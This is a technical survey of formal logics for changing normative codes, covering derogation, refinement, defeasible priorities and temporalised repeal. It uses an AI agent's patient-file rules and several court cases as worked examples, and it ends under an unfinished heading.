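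Stolpe calls such a permission an *exemption*. An act is exempt if the code forbids it, but derogating from the code to make room for an explicit permission removes the ban. In earlier versions of input/output logic, an explicit permission that contradicted the obligations made the whole code inconsistent. Stolpe had already set out this account in *A theory of permission based on the notion of derogation* (2010), which avoids the inconsistency by giving explicit permissions priority and contracting the obligations. An operator using this logic could add rule 5, the permission to send the file, without rule 6, which says that rule 5 prevails.

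Constitutional rights differ in that they usually protect against bans that nobody has yet passed. Stolpe calls this *antithetic permission*. An act is antithetically permitted if forbidding it would, given the existing obligations, also forbid something that the code explicitly permits. Suppose the company permits the agent to send files to emergency wards and obliges it to decrypt every file it sends them. If the company then banned decrypting these files, the agent could not send them without breaking a rule, so decrypting them is antithetically permitted. Stolpe proves that an act is antithetically permitted exactly when it would be an exemption if somebody added the ban. An operator could use this to check new prohibitions before they take effect.

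The definition of exemption assumes a derogation that intersects all the remainders, which discards a great deal. Stolpe acknowledges this problem and says it can be solved without changing the definitions.

### Refinement on the patient-file rules

If the operator contracts the written base by the emergency ban (a ∧ b, x), the only kernel is rule 2. The contraction removes rule 2, so the agent may send any client record to anyone.

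The refinement operator that Maranhão first proposed in 2001 avoids this by expanding the base before cutting it. Maranhão and colleagues define it for logics at least as strong as basic output. For rule 2 and the exception b, it works as follows:

1. Add the two halves of rule 2 to the base: (a ∧ b, x), the ban for emergencies, and (a ∧ ¬b, x), the ban for everything else. Rule 2 already implies both, so no duty changes.
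2. Find the kernels for (a, x). One is rule 2 alone. The other consists of the two halves, which imply rule 2 by cases.
3. Cut every kernel, but never cut the half that leaves out the exception. This removes rule 2 and the emergency half.

The remaining rule is (a ∧ ¬b, x), which is rule 2*, the ban with its exception written into the condition. The code no longer implies the general ban or the emergency ban, but it still implies the ban for every other request. The result is unique because the operator has named the exception, so there is no need to choose among remainders.

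The Tuesday problem does not arise here because nobody wrote down a ban on sending records in emergencies on Tuesdays. The ban was only a consequence of rule 2, so it disappears with rule 2. In Stolpe's closed code, the same consequence is itself a member of the set, so removing rule 2 does not automatically remove it.

The guarantee covers only the rule that the operator refines. A written reminder such as rule 3 would also need refining, and the kernel that combines rules 1 and 2 depends on a definition.

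### Changing a definition or narrowing a power

Definitions and norms need separate treatment, because a change to a definition affects every norm that uses the defined term. Maranhão and colleagues therefore put constitutive rules in one set, C, and regulative rules, which oblige, forbid or permit, in another. The facts first pass through C, which classifies them. The facts and their classifications then pass through the regulative rules. Maranhão and colleagues use an output operation that allows both chaining and reasoning by cases for the definitions, and basic output for the norms.

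They apply this to the dispute over police access to messages on a seized phone. C contains three definitions: a stored message counts as communication, a stored message counts as stored data, and stored data counts as property. The regulative rules let police access property with a search order and communications with an interception order, and forbid access without the right order. None of these rules contradicts another on its face. But if police hold a search order and no interception order, the rules both permit and forbid reading the messages.

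Maranhão and colleagues call the regulative rules in this case *consistent* and their combination with the definitions *incoherent*. They test consistency by checking the conditions that the rules themselves mention. A stricter test, requiring that a code never give conflicting duties on any input, would rule out almost any pair of norms with opposite results, since their conditions might someday hold together. A weaker test, requiring only that the code be free of conflict when no facts are given, would allow two norms with opposite results under the same condition. The phone case passes their test because the conflict appears only when a search order, a stored message and the lack of an interception order come together. An operator who checked rules one condition at a time would also miss it.

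Five different single deletions would remove the conflict:

| Deleted rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| A stored message counts as stored data | Police need an interception order. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice took this route in 2014 |
| A stored message counts as communication | A search order is enough. The same court took this route in 2016, as did Germany's Constitutional Court |
| Stored data counts as property | Search orders no longer reach any stored data |
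| Police may access property with a search order | No explicit power to search property remains |
| Police may not access communications without an interception order | Communications lose their protection |

The logic treats all five alike, but the courts chose among them by weighing values such as freedom of communication and public safety. The German court also argued that a phone's owner could have deleted the data, just as one can destroy a paper document.

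Both courts changed a definition and left the powers alone. That preserves most of the written rules but not necessarily most of their effects, because once messages no longer count as communication, any other rule that protects communications stops covering them too. Maranhão and colleagues observe that changes to definitions tend to have this drawback. The alternative is to refine the search power so that it covers only property other than stored messages, which is close to what the US Supreme Court did in *Riley v. California*. This seems the better repair for a single exception because it leaves the definitions, and every other rule that relies on them, intact.

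The number of options grows quickly. In a variant of the example, one general order authorises both searches and interceptions, and the legislature withdraws the permission to read stored messages. That permission now follows in two ways, through communication and through property, and the operator must block both. Six pairs of deletions do this. One pair contains only norms, two contain only definitions, and three contain one of each. Maranhão and colleagues prefer a mixed pair, which stops treating messages as data and removes the permission to intercept communications under a general order. Even this removes more than the legislature asked for, because the order no longer authorises the interception of phone calls.

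Theorems characterise all three kinds of contraction (of definitions, of norms and of both together). As of 2022, there were no such theorems for revising or refining combined sets, although the patient-file case requires such a change whenever a definition contributes to the unwanted ban.

*Dynamic context logic and its application to norm change* starts from a modal logic of context instead of pairs. It builds contraction and expansion into the logic and gives them a formal semantics, so one system covers changes to obligations, permissions and classificatory rules. This gives the operator another way to reason about what will hold after a change, but it does not determine which definition or norm to give up.

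### Choosing a rule language

For an operator who expects to add exceptions, these results most strongly support changing the written rules rather than the closed set of their consequences. Kernel contraction works on a written base under any of the output operations. Refinement removes an exception cleanly, whereas derogation on a closed code leaves a ban for every more specific case.

The choice between simple-minded and basic output matters most when the agent often acts on incomplete facts. Basic output lets two complementary rules have the same effect as one general rule, which refinement requires. Simple-minded output is easier to follow because every duty comes from rules whose conditions the agent has established. It fails recovery, but this matters less in practice than the theorem might suggest, because an operator who keeps old versions of the rule base can restore the original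 rule instead of reassembling it from parts. Chaining is useful for definitions, such as when a message counts as data and data counts as property, but it is riskier for duties.

None of these languages works well for duties that arise from a breach, such as "if the agent has wrongly sent a file, it must tell the patient". Makinson and van der Torre showed that their original output operations cannot handle such duties properly, so they added consistency constraints. With these constraints, a code can have several competing outputs, and the user must decide whether to accept only what all of them contain or whatever any one of them contains. Maranhão and colleagues list extending AGM-style change to these constrained logics as an open problem.

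## Formal studies of blocking, outranking or narrowing a rule

In input/output logic, an operator who wants an exception to rule 2 has to change rule 2 itself, because a ban on sending client records also covers client records in an emergency. *Defeasible logic*, which the philosopher Donald Nute introduced in the 1980s, leaves the rule alone and lets other rules stop it from taking effect. A theory in this logic has five parts:

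- *Facts* are statements about the case that nobody disputes, such as that a request concerns a patient file.
- *Strict rules*, written with →, have no exceptions. Rule 1 can be one: patient file → client record.
- *Defeasible rules*, written with ⇒, give their result unless something prevents it.
- *Defeaters*, written with ⇝, can prevent a result but never establish one.
- The *superiority relation*, written >, lists the priorities between rules with opposite results. It must not run in a circle.

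Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences*, give the condition for proving a conclusion q. One way is to derive q from the facts and strict rules alone. Otherwise, three things must hold:

1. The opposite of q does not follow from the facts and strict rules.
2. At least one strict or defeasible rule for q applies, meaning that everything in its condition is itself provable.
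3. Each rule for the opposite of q, defeaters included, either does not apply or is weaker than some strict or defeasible rule for q that does apply.

The rule that defeats an opposing rule in step 3 need not be the one that supported q in step 2, so several rules for q can together defeat the rules against it. If two opposing rules apply and neither has priority, neither result follows. The logic therefore yields a contradiction only if the facts and strict rules already contain one.

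### The patient-file exception in three encodings

Let *record* mean that the request concerns a client record, *emergency* that it carries the credentials of an emergency ward and concerns an unconscious patient, and *ban* that the agent must not send the file. The opposite, ¬ban, means that the agent may send it. Rule 2 is then r2: record ⇒ ban. The operator can add the exception in any of these ways:

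- Blocking adds r4: emergency ⇝ ¬ban.
- Outranking adds r5: emergency ⇒ ¬ban, together with r5 > r2.
- Narrowing replaces r2 by r2*: record, ¬emergency ⇒ ban.

Now a ward asks for an unconscious patient's file, so *emergency* is a fact and *record* follows from rule 1. Under blocking, both r2 and r4 apply, and no rule for the ban is stronger than r4, so step 3 fails and the ban does not follow. Neither does ¬ban, since a defeater cannot satisfy step 2. Under outranking, r5 applies and the only rule against it, r2, is weaker, so ¬ban follows. Without the priority, neither the ban nor ¬ban would follow, so r5 alone is enough to lift the ban, and the priority is needed only to derive ¬ban, the express permission. Under narrowing, r2* needs a proof of ¬emergency, which the facts rule out, so the ban does not follow. Neither does ¬ban, since no rule supports it.

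When nothing suggests an emergency, r4 and r5 do not apply and the ban follows from r2. The narrowed rule, r2*, yields no ban in that case, because in this logic failing to prove *emergency* does not prove ¬emergency. The operator can fix this by adding a second rule, the presumption ⇒ ¬emergency, which itself has exceptions, since it yields to contrary evidence.

Governatori and Rotolo (2008), in *Changing Legal Systems*, compare the same options and favour adding a rule over rewriting the old one. The logic does not require that choice. Antoniou, Billington and colleagues (2001), in *Representation results for defeasible logic*, proved that priorities add no expressive power, because a mechanical translation turns any theory with priorities into one without them that has the same conclusions. Defeaters can be eliminated in the same way. They note that priorities do offer a more natural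 way to write things down. The encodings therefore differ in how easily people can read and change them, and the difference becomes clear when a rule has to be changed a second time.

### Adding a second exception

Suppose someone obtains a file with forged ward credentials, and the agent can recognise this forgery in future. The operator wants to restore the ban for such requests. Under outranking, adding another defeater, forged ⇝ ban, removes the permission without restoring the ban, because step 3 lets only strict and defeasible rules overcome r5. If the agent treats anything no rule forbids as permitted, it still sends the file to the forger. Antoniou and colleagues deliberately excluded such counterattacks by defeaters because they found it counterintuitive that a defeater should help to establish anything.

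The working repair is a full rule, r7: forged ⇒ ban. Under blocking or outranking, r7 also needs priority over r4 or r5. Narrowing requires the fewest additions for this change, because no rule opposes r7 and it needs no priority.

That advantage disappears when the next exception lifts the ban instead of restoring it. Suppose the agent should also release files under a court order:

| Change | After blocking | After outranking | After narrowing |
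|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the ban for forged requests | Add r7 and rank it above r4 | Add r7 and rank it above r5 | Add r7 |
| Lift the ban for court orders | Add court order ⇝ ¬ban | Add court order ⇒ ¬ban and rank it above r2 | Rewrite r2* to exclude court orders, and add a presumption that there is none |

With ten exceptions, r2* has ten negative conditions and needs ten presumptions. If several rules produce the ban, each must be narrowed in the same way.

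The encodings can also start to give different results, as when a request with forged credentials arrives with a genuine court order. After blocking or outranking, r7 supports the ban and the court-order rule opposes it. Nobody has ranked the two, so the ban does not follow and the agent releases the file. After narrowing, still no rule opposes r7, so the agent refuses. The operator may want the file released, but nobody decided that it should be. Because the logic never reports a contradiction here, the operator has to search for pairs of opposing rules that can apply together and have no priority between them.

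### Changing only the priorities

Governatori and colleagues consider changing only the ranking of rules, as in a lawsuit, where a citizen cannot change the law but can argue that one norm prevails over another. In one example, a couple who both have cystic fibrosis ask for assisted reproduction. An Italian statute allows it only in cases of sterility, and the couple are not sterile. Standard medical practice in 15 EU countries would allow it. The Italian judge ranks the statute higher and refuses the request. The European Court of Human Rights reverses the ranking, so the same facts and rules now favour the couple.

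If a chain of rules leads to a conclusion without depending on two contradictory statements, ranking every rule in the chain above its opponents makes the conclusion provable. If no chain leads to the conclusion, no ranking helps. No ranking can remove a conclusion that rests on a chain no rule opposes at any point. The operator faced this problem on 10 March, when the rule base contained no rule for ¬ban and someone had to write an exception before priorities could matter. Even when rules do oppose a conclusion, a new ranking may not remove it, because the conclusion can have two supporting chains, where stopping one requires proving some statement and stopping the other requires proving its opposite.

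The same kind of question arises about facts, where it matters more to callers than to operators. In *A Computational Framework for Formalizing Rules and Managing Changes in Normative Systems*, Pasetto (2022) studies how to revise a theory by changing only its facts. For patient files, such an analysis could show which false claims a forger would have to get the agent to accept.

Governatori and colleagues distinguish three operations on priorities and match them with those of the AGM theory:

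| Operation | Before | After | AGM postulates that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction | p is provable | p is not provable | Inclusion, success, recovery and the two on conjunctions |
| Revision | The opposite of p is provable | p is provable | The two on conjunctions |
| Expansion | Neither is provable | p is provable | Those that require larger sets to stay larger and the result to be the smallest possible |

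The most important failure for an operator is that of inclusion, the AGM principle that a contraction never adds anything. Suppose the agent infers *emergency* from a caller's credentials by a defeasible rule, and the operator changes the ranking so that it no longer does. The ban that the exception had blocked then returns, so removing one conclusion has added another. This happens in any logic that withholds judgement when rules conflict, however the conclusion is removed.

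Success fails because some conclusions hold under every ranking. Recovery fails because removing p and then restoring it may not bring back the original ranking. If p could be derived through two chains and the old ranking supported one of them, the new ranking may support the other. Governatori and colleagues remark that keeping a record of the changes solves this, since one can then undo them step by step. The Levi and Harper identities fail for related reasons, so combining a contraction with an expansion may not give the same result as a direct revision.

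Rankings that give the same answer now may also differ in how easily they can be revised later. In one example, r1 and r2 support p, r3 and r4 support its opposite, and r1 > r3 and r2 > r4. To establish the opposite of p, one can rank r4 above both r1 and r2, or reverse both existing priorities. Relying on r4 alone takes less work at first, but Governatori and colleagues point out that if something later defeats r4, the revision has to be redone from the beginning. With the second solution, one only needs to add r3 > r2.

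### Priorities against content

Fungwacharakorn, Tsushima and Satoh (2022), in *Fundamental Revisions on Constraint Hierarchies for Ethical Norms*, compare changing the priorities of norms with changing their text. A constraint hierarchy contains hard constraints, which every solution must satisfy, and soft constraints of different strengths, which solutions satisfy as far as possible, starting with the strongest. *Preference revision* changes only the strengths, while *content revision* changes only what the constraints require.

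In their example, the only way to protect someone is to lie. Protecting others is a strong constraint and not lying is a weak one, so the solutions are to lie and protect, whether or not the person is a criminal. The user then objects to lying for criminals. If preference revision puts honesty above protection, nobody is protected. This removes both old solutions and adds a new one, making three changes in outcome when the user wanted one. Content revision rewrites the strong constraint to require protection without lying for a criminal. This takes three edits to the text but changes only one outcome.

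Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that preference revision can have a "huge effect", that it cannot always reach the intended result, and that finding the right change is computationally intractable. The first criticism is fair when two general norms swap priority, since the new order applies to every case. It applies less easily to r5 > r2, because r5 applies only in emergencies and its priority over r2 makes no difference elsewhere. But even a narrow priority can affect conclusions further along a chain of rules. Governatori and colleagues construct a theory in which reversing one priority establishes p but alters the status of five statements, while adding two priorities along another route alters only three, so the revision with the fewest edits may not have the fewest effects.

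A weakness of content revision is that the smallest possible change in outcomes corrects only the case that prompted the complaint, not similar cases. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues prove that their procedure for excluding an unwanted solution changes only that solution, provided that the soft constraints still rule something out afterwards. A solution here is a complete description of a case, with a value for every variable. If the model also contained ten irrelevant yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is Tuesday, excluding all lies for criminals could take 1,024 separate corrections, one for each combination of those facts.

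### How far an exception should reach

The most recent work on revising defeasible theories, *DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026), concerns the scope of an exception. It builds revision tasks from the Gene Ontology, a curated database of what genes do, and uses the same proof condition as above. Each task removes an exception from a theory and presents an observation that contradicts one of the theory's predictions. The solver must add an exception so that this prediction no longer follows but every other prediction still does. A program compares all the theory's consequences before and after the edit, so any exception with the right effects counts as correct.

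The test was too easy. Simple symbolic repairs passed it on every task, because an exception that names only the observed individual is enough to pass. For example, an exception for one penguin corrects the prediction that this penguin flies, but not the same mistake about the next penguin. In the patient-file case, an exception for the request of 1 March would take effect and change nothing else, so the next ward would still be refused.

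As a check on the program, Cooper and colleagues tried a broad exception, a defeater that blocks a relation between the observed individual and anything else whenever that relation would otherwise hold. It removed the unwanted prediction in all 36 revision tasks, but in 34 of them it also removed predictions that should have stayed, and the program rejected it in those 34.

Their proposed stricter test lists further cases that the exception must cover and cases that it must leave alone. An edit passes if it removes exactly the listed predictions. As of October 2026, they were still building the tasks for it. An operator could write such a list for patient files, with other wards and other unconscious patients as cases to cover, and insurers and conscious patients as cases to leave alone. The test compares only what disappears, so new conclusions do not count against an edit. This matters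 for rules of conduct because removing one conclusion from a defeasible theory can allow another, so the operator should also check what the agent newly has to do or may do.

### Removing a rule or blocking its effects

In *Legal contractions*, Governatori, Rotolo and colleagues (2013) argue that legal contraction covers three operations: removing rules, adding exceptions and changing priorities. They add that the operation must sometimes act on an intermediate conclusion that leads to the unwanted one. In the patient-file case, that could mean blocking the step from patient file to client record. If rule 1 is strict, however, no defeater or priority can block that step, and the operator has to edit rule 1. So when drafters write a definition as a strict rule, later exceptions to it have to be made by editing that rule.

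The result also depends on whether the contraction targets a conclusion or a single rule. Governatori and Rotolo first consider contracting by a conclusion, which means adding a defeater against it that no rule outranks. If the company also forbids sending files that are evidence in a lawsuit, contracting by the ban on sending lifts both prohibitions. Their more precise method ranks the defeater above the target rule and below every other rule with the same result, so those other rules still apply. The defeater r4 needs the same refinement because it blocks any ban on sending in an emergency, whereas rule 4 in the original rule base named only rule 2. The operator can rank the lawsuit rule above r4, but must remember to do the same for each new ban that should hold in emergencies.

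Governatori and Rotolo also show what can go wrong when a contraction works on conclusions rather than on the rules behind them. Suppose that people with a high income must by law pay the top rate of tax, and that Nino has a high income. One can list everything that follows, delete "Nino has a high income" from the list, and generate a new set of rules from what remains. This satisfies all the AGM postulates, but the new code has only one rule, which applies the top rate whatever the income, so correcting the evidence about one taxpayer has changed the tax law for everyone.

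They acknowledge that the exception-adding operator "fails to remove norms". Rule 2 remains in the rule base, and only its effects disappear. They consider this suitable for exceptions but not for repeal.

Alchourrón's objection that such logics hide a change of premises applies here, because the ban no longer follows even though rule 2 looks unchanged. According to the legal theorist Giovanni Sartor, Alchourrón wanted interpreters instead to merge rules and exceptions into a coherent whole first and then apply ordinary deduction to the result. Lawyers sometimes do this. Maranhão and colleagues observe that Brazil's criminal code punishes abortion in one provision and exempts some abortions by physicians in another. The two provisions conflict if read literally, so lawyers reconstruct them as two rules with separate conditions.

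Sartor replies that a norm is defeasible precisely when people can add exceptions to it without changing its content. He thinks merging a norm with its exceptions is useful for a small set of norms when one wants to work out every application in advance. But the merged text no longer shows the choices that produced it. EU law, for instance, generally requires consent before anyone processes personal data, but makes many exceptions to protect other people's rights or social interests. A flat list of conditions would give the same answers in settled cases, but it would not show which interest justified which exception. Interpreters need to know that when they decide how far an exception extends or whether to reconsider it.

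Maranhão and colleagues offer a more conciliatory answer. They separate a rule's *validity*, whether it belongs to the code, from its *efficacy*, whether it can produce effects, and hold that AGM methods are better suited to validity and methods like those of Governatori and Rotolo to efficacy. For example, Brazil's 1998 software law made most of authors' moral rights, such as the right to withdraw a work, inapplicable to software. Those rights stayed in the copyright law and continued to protect novelists, so they remained valid but lost their efficacy for software.

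This answers the charge that blocking misdescribes what happened to rule 2, but part of the objection remains. A reader can find and date an added defeater because it is a visible line in the rule base. Changing a priority leaves the wording of every rule the same, and its effects may appear several steps further along a chain. An operator who has to explain a decision therefore needs a record of which rules applied and which of them prevailed, as well as the text of the rules.

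## Formal models of repeal and retroactive change in law

A new rule base determines how an agent should act from now on, but not what happens to decisions the agent made under the old one. The distinction between abrogation and annulment matters for those earlier decisions. Abrogation ends a rule only for the future, so a court may still have to apply it to events that occurred while it was in force. Annulment also cancels the rule's past effects, for example when a constitutional court finds the rule invalid. *Leges mortales* (2021), a study of Roman law, draws a similar line between laws that lose their effect for the future and flawed laws that lose their validity.

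Usage varies between legal systems. According to Governatori and Rotolo, jurists accept that an abrogation may cancel some, but not all, past effects. Much of this literature uses "derogation" to mean adding an exception rather than removing a norm.

Lawyers sometimes want to cancel one past effect of a norm but keep another that followed from it. Governatori and Rotolo imagine a 2006 norm that classes anyone with an income below 5,000 euros as needy, and a second norm that gives needy people free council housing. In 2007 the legislature repeals the first norm retroactively, lowers the threshold to 3,000 euros and grants needy people medical aid. Jurists may argue that someone who earned 4,000 euros should keep the housing but no longer count as needy, because needy people now also get medical aid.

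One law can also have several dates. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Temporalised Belief Revision in the Law* (Tamargo, Martinez and colleagues, 2019) discusses Italy's budget law for 2018, which passed on 23 December 2017 and came into force on 1 January 2018. One of its provisions applied only from 1 January 2019, while some of its tax effects reached back to December 2017.

### Why revision without time fell short

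Governatori and Rotolo first tried to define both kinds of repeal without mentioning time. Suppose one rule makes it a breach to send a client record, and another suspends any agent that commits a breach. The company then annuls the first rule. Contracting the set of conclusions by "breach" leaves "suspended" in the set with nothing to support it. Deleting everything that follows from "breach" also lifts any suspension that the agent received for another reason.

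Deleting the rule from the written base and recomputing its consequences gives the right result for annulment but not for abrogation, because the breach and the suspension disappear when both should stand. The company could add the surviving effects back as bare statements, but someone would have to list them, and the new code would no longer show which rule they came from.

Retroactive changes cause a further problem because the content of the code for a given date can depend on when one asks. Suppose that the code of 1 March contains no relevant rule, that the legislature adds two rules on 5 March with effect from 1 March, and that on 10 March it removes one of them, again with effect from 1 March. The code for 1 March then contains no relevant rule if one asks before 5 March, two rules if one asks between 5 and 9 March, and one rule if one asks from 10 March onward. A single sequence of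 codes can record only one of these answers, even if one undoes all later changes, applies the retroactive change at its effective date, and then redoes the rest.

Governatori and Rotolo repeated their negative conclusion about belief and base revision in a 2010 journal article. Rotolo (2010) qualified that conclusion in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory in Defeasible Logic*, arguing that, under some restrictions, ideas from base revision can capture significant aspects of annulment, abrogation and the adding of exceptions.

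### Two timelines

*Temporalised defeasible logic*, which Governatori and Rotolo present in the second part of *Changing Legal Systems*, attaches dates to facts, rules and priorities. A rule has the form

r = (a : t₁ ⇒ b : t₂) : t₃ @ t₄

Under this rule, if a holds at t₁, then b holds at t₂. The rule is in force at t₃ and belongs to the version of the legal system that exists at t₄.

One timeline orders the versions of the law. A second runs inside each version and covers the past and future as they stand under that version. A retroactive change adopted on 10 March therefore leaves the 1 March version intact but alters the rules that the 10 March version contains for 1 March.

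Governatori and Rotolo illustrate the effect of dates with an invented tax law. From 1 January, anyone whose income has passed $100,000 by 31 January owes tax at a top rate of 50 per cent. On 15 February the legislature cuts the rate to 30 per cent. An employee who passed the threshold on 4 January faces the 50 per cent rate if she files her return on 20 January and the 30 per cent rate if she files after 15 February.

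To find out whether something holds, one proceeds in three steps:

1. Choose a version, and take the rules that it contains, including those that persist from earlier versions.
2. Choose a date within that version, and keep the rules in force on that date.
3. Apply the usual proof condition of defeasible logic to those rules, matching the dates of facts and conclusions.

A rule must be provable before anyone can use it, because *meta-rules*, whose conclusions are rules, may have changed it. A meta-rule can create, rewrite or cancel a rule. It can also have conditions, so a repeal may depend on a future event.

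Rules normally persist from one version to the next until something ends them. Conclusions also persist in some variants of the logic, but not in others. In *Back to the future*, Governatori, Rotolo and colleagues (2007) proposed such variants to distinguish changes that leave earlier conclusions in place from changes that block them.

A meta-rule abrogates a rule by replacing its content with the *void rule*, which stays in the code but can no longer produce effects. It annuls a rule by replacing the content with the *empty rule*, which amounts to removing the rule from the code. The difference matters if conclusions persist, because a conclusion carries over only while the rule that produced it remains in the code.

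Annulment needs more than this, since indirect effects can survive the loss of the direct one. Governatori and Rotolo give an example with facts a, c and f and four rules:

- r1: a ⇒ b
- r2: b, c ⇒ d
- r3: d ⇒ e
- r4: f ⇒ e

Annulling r1 removes b, but r2 is still in the code, so d would otherwise carry over from the earlier version. Governatori and Rotolo compute a *dependence set* of all conclusions that might depend on b, which here contains b, d and e. They add rules that extend the annulment from each conclusion to those that depend on it, and another rule that protects any conclusion with independent support. These rules remove b and d, while e remains because f supports it. After an abrogation, all three conclusions remain.

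### The patient-file sanction under three changes

Suppose that the agent in the patient-file case had sent the file on 1 March, in breach of rule 2, and that the company also had a penalty rule:

(8) An agent that sends a file against a ban loses its access to client records two days later, until someone restores it.

In the version of 1 March, rule 2 has been in force since 1 January. The request concerns a client record, so rule 2 yields a ban for that day. The agent sent the file, so rule 8 yields a suspension from 3 March. Suppose also that a second agent lost its access in February for sending a client record to an insurer. On 10 March the operator decides to make the exception for emergency wards, and can do so by abrogation, annulment or retroactive amendment.

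Under abrogation, the operator ends rule 2 on 10 March and replaces it that day with rule 2*, the narrowed ban. In the version of 10 March, rule 2 keeps its content for all earlier dates, so the ban for 1 March and the suspension still follow. The first agent therefore remains suspended, although any agent may now do what it did.

Under annulment, the operator cancels rule 2 from 1 January, and rule 2* takes effect on 10 March. The new version contains no ban for 1 March. The suspension is in the dependence set of that ban, so it is cancelled too, unless it has other support, such as a rule that suspends agents for failing to log a release. But the second agent's suspension also depends on rule 2, so it is cancelled as well, although nobody meant to excuse sending records to insurers.

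Under a retroactive amendment, the operator keeps rule 2 and, on 10 March, adds two rules with effect from 1 March. Rule 5 is the permission for emergencies, and rule 6 gives it priority over rule 2. In the new version, rules 2 and 5 both apply to the ward's request, and rule 5 prevails. The ban therefore no longer applies to that request, and rule 8 no longer yields a suspension. The insurer's request was not an emergency, so the second agent stays suspended. Of the three changes, only this one lifts the penalty that should be lifted and no other.

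The result for the first agent assumes that the new version derives its conclusions afresh. *Norm Modifications in Defeasible Logic*, by Governatori, Palmirani and colleagues, works through a case with the same structure, in which a new rule retroactively overrides an old obligation. A further duty that depended on the obligation holds from the earlier viewpoint but not from the later one. If conclusions persisted across versions instead, the suspension could carry over through rule 8, which is unchanged. The operator would then have to cancel the suspension separately, as annulment does.

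Under all three changes, the version of 1 March still contains the ban, so an auditor can establish that the agent broke the rules as they stood and decide separately whether it should still be penalized.

The agent in the original example, by contrast, refused to send the ward the file on 1 March. Neither a retroactive permission nor a retroactive duty to send it would get the file to the ward any sooner. The permission would not make the refusal a breach, because nobody has to use a permission, but the duty would make it a breach of a rule that did not exist at the time.

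### Revision with time intervals

Tamargo and colleagues return to belief revision and add time. Each sentence in their finite base holds during an interval, and two opposite sentences conflict only where their intervals overlap. For example, a rule can state that anyone unemployed from 1980 to 1983 has a tax exemption from 1984 to 1986.

Suppose that the base also records a citizen who was unemployed from 1980 to 1985, and that a new government revokes the exemption for 1985 and 1986. The operator then works as follows:

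1. It finds the kernels for the exemption in any part of 1985 and 1986.
2. In each kernel, it selects only sentences that state the exemption directly or have it as their conclusion. Here that is the exemption rule.
3. It cuts 1985 and 1986 out of the interval for which the rule grants the exemption, which leaves 1984.
4. It adds the new norm, that no exemption applies in 1985 and 1986.

In symbols, with K for the base, αᴶ for a new sentence α that holds during interval J, and S for the sentences selected in step 2,

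K ⊗ αᴶ = (K \ S) ∪ out(S, J) ∪ {αᴶ}

where out(S, J) contains whatever remains of those sentences outside J. A sentence that extends beyond J on both sides splits in two, and one that lies wholly inside J disappears.

This procedure always removes the last step of a proof, so it does not need the ranking that other kernel contractions require. In the patient-file case, it would remove rule 2 and never the definition in rule 1. However, it changes only the period in which a rule applies, not the rule's condition. It can suspend the ban on sending client records for all of March, but it cannot narrow the ban to requests that are not emergencies.

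Tamargo and colleagues state a theorem that characterises the operator by five postulates. Under these postulates, the new sentence holds throughout its interval, nothing else holds at a time when it did not hold before, and the result contains no contradiction. If two new sentences conflict with the same parts of the base, revising by either one removes the same things. A sentence already in the base stays if and only if it cannot support a contradiction with the new one at an overlapping time.

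The postulate on contradictions seems to fail when facts arrive after norms. Suppose the government revokes the exemption before the base records any unemployed citizen. The base cannot yet prove the exemption for anyone, so the operator finds no kernels and leaves the rule unchanged. When someone then adds the fact that a citizen was unemployed from 1980 to 1983, the operator looks only for proofs that the citizen was *not* unemployed. It finds none, so it adds the fact, and the base then both grants and denies the exemption for 1985. This would matter a great deal for an agent, which takes in new facts with every request.

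*Temporalised Belief Revision in the Law* (Tamargo, Martinez and colleagues, 2017) presents an earlier version of the operator, which also gives each rule an interval during which it is in force. But its definition of derivation never uses that interval, so a rule can produce conclusions even when it is not in force. The 2019 version drops the interval. Both versions return a single current base, which cannot show what the code required before the latest change. *Time, Defeasible Logic and Belief Revision*, by the same researchers, compares defeasible logic, which reasons with points in time, and belief revision, which reasons with intervals. The two timelines of defeasible logic are more useful for sanctions, because an auditor needs the old code as well as the new one.

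### Changes to temporary norms

An operator who is unsure about an exception might adopt it for thirty days. *Changes to Temporary Norms* (Cristani, Olivieri and Rotolo, 2017) extends temporalised defeasible logic to rules with an expiry date. It describes four operations, which move the date earlier or later and either keep or cancel the rule's effects in the period concerned.

Italian emergency decrees lapse after sixty days unless parliament converts them into law. The converting law usually ends the decree early and often changes its content. In one example of a different kind of change, a law lets people fish in ponds without a licence until the end of June, provided that they obtain one by then. The licensing office falls behind, so in May the government lets them fish without a licence until July, but does not extend the deadline for applications. This prolongs one effect of the law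 without changing another.

The patient-file exception could raise the same issue. Suppose that a ward that obtains a file under the thirty-day exception may consult it for sixty days, and that the operator ends the exception after two weeks. Moving the expiry date does not by itself settle whether the ward keeps its access. (Duties that an agent has not yet discharged when its norms change present a similar problem.)

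Cristani and colleagues also describe *ghost norms*, which are abrogated from their first day but continue to have effects. The current code would contain no trace of the rule behind those effects.

### Rules that regulate rule change

Legal systems also have rules about who may change the rules, and how. In *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?*, King, Dignum and Jonker represent these as constitutive rules, for instance that a majority vote in parliament counts as adding a rule. Whether an attempted change is valid depends on the rules in force, which earlier or later changes may have altered.

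In one of their cases, both a parliament and a monarch can change rules retroactively. Parliament enacts a duty to paint new fences white, and someone builds a fence. The monarch retroactively cancels the duty. Parliament then retroactively removes the monarch's power to cancel rules, so the cancellation becomes invalid and the duty to paint the fence returns. Something similar could happen in the company if the board decided in April that the operator had never had authority to make exceptions. The exception of 10 March would lapse retroactively, and every release under it would become a breach.

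Some changes undermine themselves. Suppose parliament retroactively repeals the rule that gives it the power to repeal. If the repeal worked, parliament would have had no power to make it. King and colleagues handle this by looking for histories that are consistent with all the changes they contain, and preferring those in which more changes succeed, starting with the earliest. The self-defeating repeal then fails. They show that at least one such history always exists, but leave the implementation to future work.

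The validity of a rule change may also depend on its effects. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids retroactive criminalisation. King and colleagues model it as a condition on rule changes and apply it to a simplified version of UK tax law, in which a backdated duty to pay tax counts as criminalising people. In their example, the government tries to retroactively replace a lenient tax rule with an older, stricter one. The removal succeeds because it criminalises nobody, but the restoration fails because it would create a past duty, which leaves the country with no tax rule. An operator should therefore make related edits succeed or fail together. Otherwise the company could remove rule 2 and then find that it had no authority to adopt rule 2*.

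Separate changes can also conflict. Governatori and colleagues list twelve kinds of conflict between annulling a rule, replacing all or part of it, and adding an exception to it. A conflict arises only when both changes take effect at the same time. For example, one operator might annul rule 2 from 10 March while another adds an exception to it from the same date. Because the meta-rules behind such changes are defeasible, a priority between the meta-rules can determine which change succeeds.

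### Records needed for a retroactive change

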